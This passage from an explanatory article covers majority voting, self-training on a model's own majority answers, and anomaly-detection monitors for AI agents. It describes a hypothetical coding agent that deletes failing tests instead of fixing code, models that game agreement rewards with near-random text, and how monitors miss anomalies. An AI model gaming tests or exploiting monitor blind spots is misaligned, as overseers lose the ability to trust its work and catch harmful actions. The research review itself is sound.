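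Some of the errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the input. For example, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". In another example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

McCoy and colleagues scored single answers, so these results don't show how well voting would work. A wrong decoding could be any of a huge number of sentences, and if the wrong answers mostly differ from each other, the right answer can still win with 13% of the votes. Voting is riskier for counting tasks, because many of the wrong answers may be the same round number.

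In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the effect persisted in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

o1-preview had much less trouble with unusual versions of common tasks. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, which is far rarer in text than using the first. But on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i", it did worse when it had to sort them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

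Clear instructions can reduce this kind of error. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically written prompts on the same cipher task and found that they helped more with unusual shifts than with common ones. This may be because the prompts explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet, so the model has a procedure to follow and relies less on familiar examples.

Familiarity also affects which wrong answer a model chooses. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each option was. When the models made mistakes, they tended to choose the better-known options. But making the wrong options more famous sometimes raised accuracy (from 29.3% to 33.6% for one model), because a famous option that has little to do with the question is easy to rule out.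 Popularity may therefore concentrate a model's errors more than it increases their number, and a wrong answer is more likely to win a vote when errors are concentrated on it.

A right answer can also be rare because most people who write about the question get it wrong. A model trained to predict their text is likely to learn the misconception, and taking more samples from it only repeats the error. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often choose the same wrong option, so adding a second model may not help much.

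### The "surprisingly popular" rule

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer when most people share a misconception. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if it isn't the most common.

For example, ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Suppose 60% say yes and predict, on average, that 85% of people will say yes. The other 40% say no, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

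0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 75% = 81%.

Only 60% said yes, less than predicted. The other 40% said no, more than the predicted 19%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and the rule picks it.

The rule can also reject minority answers. If 10% of people hold a fringe belief but people predict on average that 20% will, the rule rejects the belief because it is less popular than expected. The rule works when the people who know the right answer also know that many others will get it wrong.

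Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cite studies in which the surprisingly popular rule found the truth when most people were wrong, but in their own tests with language models it did worse than a plain vote. When they simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% answering questions with two options, a plain vote was right 85.1% of the time and the rule 79.9%. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

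However, they did not ask the models to predict each other's answers, which is an important part of the original rule. Instead, they estimated the predictions from how often pairs of models agreed over many questions, after shuffling the option labels. These estimates can't capture any information a model might have about a particular misconception, such as the one about Philadelphia.

In this version, votes from models that usually agree with the others also count for less, and these models are often the most accurate. Ai and colleagues give an example in which two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the rule picks their answer.

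Reversing the rule to give more weight to models that usually agree with the others raised accuracy to 90.5% in the simulation. With four real models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the gain was small, from 89.3% with a plain vote to 90.0%. Shared errors remained hard to correct. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, a plain vote was right 17.2% of the time and the reversed rule 18.7%. Weighting each model by its estimated accuracy raised accuracy on these questions to 24.8%.

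A closer test of Prelec's idea would ask each model to predict how other models, or people, would answer the same question. The method could help only when some of the models give the right answer, because it has to choose from their answers.

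## Training a model on its own most likely answers

A majority vote changes the answer a user sees but not the model. Some developers also train the model to give the answer that won the vote. This method needs no answer key, which helps when experts are expensive or nobody knows the solution. But if a wrong answer wins the vote, the model learns to give it more often.

### How agreement becomes a reward

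*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program finds the most common final answer. A solution earns one point if it ends in that answer and nothing otherwise. The program then uses 32 of the solutions to update the model.

The update usually relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each solution with the others for the same question:

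advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every solution in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 50% of the time and two others 30% and 20% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect of one full update under the usual KL penalty. It multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β at 1, the winner's probability becomes

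(0.5 × 2.718) / (0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5) = 73%.

The next table applies this to two questions. The most common answer is correct for the first question, but the correct answer to the second is the one with 30%.

| | Before | After one full update | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: right answer | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Question 2: most common wrong answer | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Question 2: right answer | 30% | 16% | 3% |

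The calculation is the same for both questions because the reward does not depend on which answer is right. A real training step moves the model only part of this distance. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if training keeps rewarding the same answer and each step makes that answer more likely, the model ends up giving it every time.

Other methods reward confidence directly, without a vote. One rewards low entropy, so the model earns more when it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a related measure called self-certainty:

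self-certainty = average over the text of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a two-token vocabulary, a 50/50 prediction scores zero and a 90/10 prediction scores 0.51, whichever token is correct.

### What models gain

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions from each benchmark, without the answers. The table shows how often a single attempt was right before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500 is a broader set of maths problems.

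| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were also more accurate than a vote among 64 answers from the original model. Training therefore did more than teach the model to repeat the answer that originally won each vote, which could at best have matched the vote's accuracy. Training on one question can improve the answers to others, so the votes become more accurate as training continues.

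Self-certainty gave similar gains in maths. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems, and its MATH-500 score rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on either the true answers or the majority answers instead raised it to 63.6%. On a set of programming problems, the self-certainty model improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two models got slightly worse.

Some of these gains probably come from learning to present an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per solution. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 with training, so many of its original solutions may have been cut off at the limit. Before training, the smallest model that Zhao, Kang and colleagues used scored zero on the programming problems because it wrote repetitive nonsense.

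An experiment by He, Zuo and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong. Its scores on two other sets of problems still rose, so the correctness of the labels can't explain the improvement.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers and tested it on problems outside the training set. With two of three training sets, it did about as well at its peak as a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped.

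By then, the model was responding to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This maximizes the reward, because solutions that always end in the same answer always agree.

He, Zuo and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a smaller model. They tuned the training settings extensively, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also compared five rewards, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

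The average can also rise while a model gets worse at some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked three models' performance on each problem during training (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Overall, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, learned to solve 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%.

The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it got worse at 53.8% of the problems and learned 0.2%, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues describe the problems it got worse at as going from correct to incorrect. That can't be true of all of them if the 53.8% and the 52.1% come from the same point in training, because the average could then be at most 46.2%. The model must have lost only part of its accuracy on many of them.

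On the problems that this model got worse at or never solved, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had the most votes, the model rarely recovered.

### What separates success from failure

For a question with two possible answers, the dividing line is a starting accuracy of 50%, as in the jury theorem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that one generally can't tell from the model's own answers which side of the line a question is on, because a firm majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

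When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one is more likely to win the vote if the errors are spread across different wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, the right answer won the vote on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because most wrong solutions did not match the winning answer and so correctly earned no reward.

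That figure can be high even when every solution that earns a point is wrong. Suppose 32 solutions include three with the right answer, five that share a wrong answer, and 24 with other wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, so those five solutions earn points and the three right ones don't. The other 24 correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are still correct. In a similar audit of MATH-500 training, *TRUER* (2026) found that most reward errors were points given to wrong answers, even late in training.

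Starting accuracy also doesn't fully predict the gain. Zuo and colleagues' smaller Qwen model started at 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% on the hardest, and training raised these scores to 71.2% and 39.2%. The model probably had more relevant knowledge for the easy problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that a Qwen model gained 16.3 points on MATH-500 but only 3.0 on a set of logic problems, where it started at 2.2%.

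Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. In He, Zuo and colleagues' tests, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. A model can memorise a separate answer to each of a few problems, but with thousands of new ones it may be easier to learn a single answer to use for all of them.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. Developers can stop training early, using accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. They can take all the labels from the original model so that the labels don't change during training. Or they can train only on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the original model's answers agree.

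Another approach is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large such a bonus must be. Suppose all but one of a group of G solutions give the same answer, and each solution's bonus is c times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. The solution that differs then gets a bonus c × log(G − 1) larger than the others get. For its total reward to be higher, this difference must exceed the one point the others get for agreeing, so c must exceed 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.29 for a group of 32.

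In their test on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but single attempts became less accurate. The bonus keeps the right answer available but doesn't identify it, since a rare wrong answer gets the same bonus. Hwang and Hwang prove that methods which treat all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority answer.

### Rare solutions when a verifier gives the reward

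A verifier rewards the right answer even when it isn't the most common one. On the second question in the worked example, one full update with a verifier would raise the right answer's probability from 30% to 54%, instead of lowering it to 16%.

Common solutions still have an advantage. If a model writes one correct proof 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, both earn the same reward. An ideal update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the first proof remains 100 times as likely.

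In practice, the rare proof is at an even greater disadvantage, because training can reinforce only the solutions that the model samples. A group of 32 samples has a 97% chance of including a solution that the model produces 10% of the time, but only a 3% chance of including one that it produces 0.1% of the time. If no solution in the group is correct, the model learns nothing from the reward.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports a further bias against rare correct solutions, even when the model does sample them. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For each theorem, they ranked the correct proofs by their original probability and measured which became more likely. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the rarest.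 The researchers suspect the cause is how the optimiser adjusts the model, since the objective itself does not favour likely proofs.

Their remedy reduces the reward for familiar proofs. If G is the group size and rank 0 is the most probable proof, a correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G.

A correct proof therefore receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable in the group and almost 1 if it is the least probable. An incorrect proof receives 0 regardless of its probability.

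The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version proved with 32 attempts per theorem during a single run through the set:

| Training method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness bonus | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness bonus and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

Repeating the update helps because GRPO limits how much it changes each proof's probability. Once the familiar proofs reach that limit, the second update changes the others. The last three versions also used a stronger KL penalty, so the bonus does not account for all of their advantage over standard GRPO. The researchers report that the stronger penalty alone did not substantially improve results over many attempts.

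On theorems outside the training set, the bonus substantially raised the chance of finding a proof when the model had many attempts, but slightly lowered it when the model had only one or two. This is usually worthwhile for someone with a proof checker, because the checker can reject the failed attempts automatically.

### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Researchers measure success over many attempts with pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

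pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 96% of such problems on average, and the trained model solves 50%.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training with a verifier often does little more than concentrate a model on correct answers it could already produce. Their trained models did better than the base models when given a few attempts, but worse when given many. He, Fried and Welleck saw the same pattern with standard GRPO, which helped with up to 16 attempts but did worse than no training when the number of attempts was large.

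Some evidence suggests that this narrowing is avoidable. In He, Fried and Welleck's largest experiment, the version with the bonus proved 88.8% of the test theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the model they started from. An existing model that DeepSeek trained with ordinary GRPO also reached 87.5%. But DeepSeek hasn't released its training problems, so some of the test theorems may have been among them.

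*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond the abilities of its base model if developers help it with problems it never solves. Without help, the model produces no correct solutions to those problems for training to reinforce. One form of help is a curriculum, which arranges the training problems so that the model can start solving the hard ones.

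Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly any proof. Comparing models is therefore useful only at a practical number of attempts. The type of problem also matters, since a model can sometimes guess a number or a multiple-choice letter but is very unlikely to guess a complete proof.

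Current evidence suggests that standard training with a verifier often narrows the range of solutions a model produces, but that rewarding correct answers does not have to cause this. Much of the evidence comes from small open models, so it may not apply to the largest ones.

### Keeping rare good responses in preference data

Developers can also protect rare responses when they choose which examples to train on. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues do this for preference training, which normally pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Their method uses the rarest response that meets a quality threshold as the preferred one and the most common response that falls below it as the rejected one.

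The threshold limits the loss of quality but doesn't eliminate it. If the best story scores 9 out of 10, the threshold is 7 and the rarest story above it scores 7.5, the model is trained on a story 1.5 points below the best. A higher threshold reduces this loss but leaves fewer unusual stories to choose from. The method also depends on fair scores. If a reward model scores unusual writing too low, some good responses will never reach the threshold.

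*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes related methods that give unusual responses more weight during training or reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measured what variety costs when a model learns from example answers instead of comparisons. They gave the model several good answers to each prompt, chosen to differ from each other. They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that different noise could lead to different answers. These are the results for short stories, with both scores out of 100:

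| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B: diversity | Qwen2.5-7B: quality | Llama 3.1 8B: diversity | Llama 3.1 8B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Varied answers | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Varied answers and noise | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

Varied answers alone lowered the Qwen model's quality by 1.9 points but raised the Llama model's. On a second writing task, quality fell by 1.9 points for the Qwen model and 1.0 for the Llama model. When noise was added as well, both models scored higher on both tasks than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. The quality scores came from language models, so any bias toward familiar writing could affect them.

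### Where developers can check correctness directly

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the previous ones, regardless of how often anyone has written a similar proof. It applies the same test to a two-line textbook proof as to a long, unfamiliar one. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they had certified a 17-million-line proof found with AI.

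He, Zuo and colleagues list other tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A computer can run a program against tests, or compare a proposed integral with numerical estimates at several points. Unlike a vote among the model's own answers, these checks don't become less reliable as the model changes.

But a verifier can only check what its designers specified. A program may pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. A valid proof may establish the wrong claim if someone mistranslated the problem into Lean. A verifier that compares only final answers will reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

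If there is no separate checker, the model can sometimes check its own work. He, Zuo and colleagues tried this on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model judged whether each of its solutions was correct, and using these judgements as rewards worked much better than rewarding low entropy. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit its own judgement, but their accuracy later recovered. But the base model succeeded with only one of the two checking instructions they tried, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

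Many tasks have no reliable check. No program can establish whether a story is moving, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, or whether a summary keeps the most important points. A forecast can be checked only after the event. People may reasonably disagree about what makes a good reply to someone who is grieving.

Majority voting is also hard to use on these tasks, because there is no clear rule for when two essays count as the same answer. Developers can still compute self-certainty for any text, but without a separate measure of quality, they can't tell when greater confidence no longer corresponds to better answers.

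## Treating unusual behaviour as a warning sign

Once a model is in use, people give it many tasks that no proof checker or test suite covers. A monitor can still compare each action with a record of past actions and raise an alert when one looks unusual. This relies on two inferences: that unusual actions are suspect, and that usual actions are safe. Either can fail while the other holds, as these two invented systems show:

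| | Harmful among unusual actions | Harmful among usual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | 10 of 1,000 | 0 of 9,000 |
| Coding agent | 10 of 10 | 190 of 9,990 |

The customer-service agent's usual actions are all safe, but so are 99% of its unusual ones, perhaps because customers make many odd requests. All of the coding agent's unusual actions are harmful, but 190 of its usual actions are harmful too. This could happen if the agent often deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, because the record that defines what is normal then includes that habit.

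### How many alerts are false

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

An alert is still strong evidence of harm, because it makes an action about 90 times more likely to be harmful, raising the chance from 0.01% to 0.9%. The second inference is also reliable here. Only 10 of the 989,911 actions without an alert are harmful, about a tenth of the average rate.

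Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly change the share of alerts that are false. If the monitor caught all 100, there would still be 9,999 false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 90 true alerts and 1,000 false ones.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

The best theoretical case for trusting usual actions comes from the quantilizer, a decision rule that Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) for AI systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about. MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, summarises the rule in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they are expected to serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

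This limits how much more likely any action can become. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

With q at 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, so the ordinary expected harm is one unit. In the worst case, all the harmful actions rank in the top tenth, so the quantilizer picks a harmful one 1% of the time and expected harm is ten units. If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the ranking, expected harm stays at one unit. A system that always takes the top-ranked action would do 1,000 units of harm every time if that action were harmful.

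This bound holds even if nobody recognises which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The KL penalty protects against reward errors in a related way, but it limits the average departure from the reference, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become.

A quantilizer also keeps excellent unusual actions rare. If people would think of a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer produces it at most once in 100,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

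The bound also depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If 1% of them are harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose harmful ones 10% of the time. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The bound weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and people take each step 1% of the time, so they complete the plan once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take each one 10% of the time and complete the plan once in 1,000 attempts. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

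Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how good an action's unstated effects can be. Without one, people's ordinary actions could look acceptable on average because a few hugely beneficial actions offset some terrible ones, and a quantilizer might drop the beneficial actions and keep the terrible ones. If unstated effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee.

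Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop along, but its stated goal was to lean forward. Under a standard learning algorithm, the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the standard algorithm in all three games. They did substantially better than imitating people only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

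### Why high likelihood does not mean normal

An obvious way for a monitor to measure how unusual something is would be to use a model trained on normal cases and flag anything to which the model assigns a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this can fail badly. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers.

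Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, new photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average house number was about 3,300 bits more probable than the average photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

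Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to variance. Images that vary less can fall closer to the centre of the distribution the model has learned, where density is highest. Similarly, repetitive text and boilerplate have low perplexity. A monitor that flags only improbable text could therefore rate an agent as very normal when it is stuck in a loop, making the same request hundreds of times.

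The typical-set test from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* judges images in batches and also flags batches that are too predictable. It measures how far a batch's average negative log-likelihood is from the average for the training data. To set the threshold, it draws many batches from held-out normal images and finds the gap that only 1% of them exceed.

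For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of normal batches. But it failed on other pairs of datasets. One model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. With a model trained on faces, photographs from another dataset were slightly closer to the expected average than new faces, so no threshold could have separated them. The test also needs batches, which is a drawback for a monitor that has to judge one action at a time.

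Researchers disagree about why likelihood fails to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models rather than the difference between high density and the typical set. They argue that nobody would expect to find a house number in a collection of animal and vehicle images, however large, so an accurate model should give house numbers a probability of zero. If they are right, better models would make likelihood more useful.

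They also prove that no test of single cases can beat chance against every possible alternative. For example, if someone swaps a fair die for one that always lands on three, every throw still has a probability of one in six under the fair-die model, so a likelihood score can't detect the swap. A different score could, but it would miss some other change. Anyone who builds a monitor therefore assumes something about what the harmful cases will look like.

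Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an error-free model could not determine which cases are outliers, because density depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the time an agent takes to finish a task follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. Measured in minutes, density is highest near zero, so a one-second task looks more normal than a ten-minute one. If the monitor uses the logarithm of the time instead, density peaks at ten minutes and is about 220 times lower at one second, even though the data contain the same information. The typical-set test has the same weakness. The argument concerns continuous measurements, so it applies to the numbers inside a model but not directly to token probabilities.

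### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Some monitors use those internal numbers to look for unusual processing. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there, but they could also show one because a thief has tampered with them. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so a monitor has to check whether the model made its prediction for the normal reason.

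The aim is to find cases that the model processes unusually, even if the inputs look ordinary. Ideally, a strange but harmless request would raise no alarm as long as the model processed it in the usual way, which would help people who make unusual requests.

ARC hoped to develop formal explanations of normal behaviour and check whether each new case fits them. Experiments have mostly used a simpler method:

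1. Collect trusted cases, in which people know that the model behaved properly.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally.
3. Calculate the average of these activations, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each one varies and which ones rise and fall together.
4. For a new case with activations x, calculate the distance from the average.
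5. Raise an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the level that 1% of trusted cases exceed.

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average, taking account of how the activations normally vary together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A case with both activations 2 above average has a distance of 2.1. A case with one 2 above average and the other 2 below has a distance of 8.9, although both cases are the same straight-line distance from the average.

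Distance from trusted cases may be the wrong thing to measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that detect unusual inputs using the internal features of a classifier trained only on normal classes. A program trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and these may not reveal that a picture shows something else. A large language model learns many more features, but a monitor built on them could miss unusual behaviour for a similar reason.

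### Tests on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the approach on models with known faults. They trained two small open models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted cases were easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors had to tell the two groups apart on hard questions with new names.

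The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the detectors tested:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
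| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but inconsistently on other tasks, and none worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's scores were low because it never properly learned the faulty behaviour for science questions, hemispheres or sentence pairs, so there was little to detect. But it did learn the faulty behaviour for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than chance on average on those tasks.

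The best detector for a task often did much better than these averages, with perfect scores on several arithmetic tasks. But a developer can't tell which detector is best without examples of the anomaly, and the method is meant for failures nobody has seen yet.

Even the high AUROCs are less impressive when anomalies are rare. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 catches only about 30% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate, as in the example of a million actions, would require an AUROC of about 0.995.

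The detectors also flagged the faulty rule when it happened to give the right answer. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, AUROC was 0.83 on questions where the rule's answer was right and 0.79 where it was wrong. This fits ARC's aim of detecting unusual reasons for an output, but a developer who treated every alert as an error would often be wrong.

Johnston and colleagues warn that the tasks are artificial and that detectors might do no better than chance in real use. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that the team's new methods, which estimate how much each part of a model affects the output, did not consistently beat methods that use activations alone. Judging whole batches worked better than judging single cases, as it did with the typical-set test.

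### Monitoring agents at work

Several recent monitors look at an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes on a task. *TraceAegis* (2025) classifies trajectories as normal or abnormal using only the order, inputs and outputs of the agent's calls to other programs, because the agent's prompts and reasoning may be confidential.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for its monitor on synthetic tests. F1 combines the share of anomalies that a monitor catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95 but took more than half a second per check, compared with 32 milliseconds for the monitor. These scores depend heavily on how common anomalies are in the test. If half the test cases are anomalous and both shares are 0.94, the monitor wrongly flags 6% of normal cases. In the example of a million actions, it would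 raise about 60,000 false alarms to catch 94 harmful actions.

Test cases can also make monitoring look easier or harder than it is in practice. *TrajAD* (2026) creates anomalous trajectories by introducing errors into model trajectories that solve a task correctly. General-purpose language models had trouble telling the two apart, while a specially trained monitor did much better. But because the test contrasts correct trajectories with flawed ones, it may be a poor guide to how monitors handle trajectories that are unusual but harmless, such as an odd job that a user wants done.

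*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. Its tests include harmless "behavioural twins", which are permitted programs that run the same script and make the same pattern of connections as an agent, differing only in the remote service they contact. Rules based on behaviour alone must either flag both programs or miss both. The paper's own detector tells them apart by checking which service the program contacts. Whether a program has permission depends on company policy, so data about its behaviour cannot settle the question.

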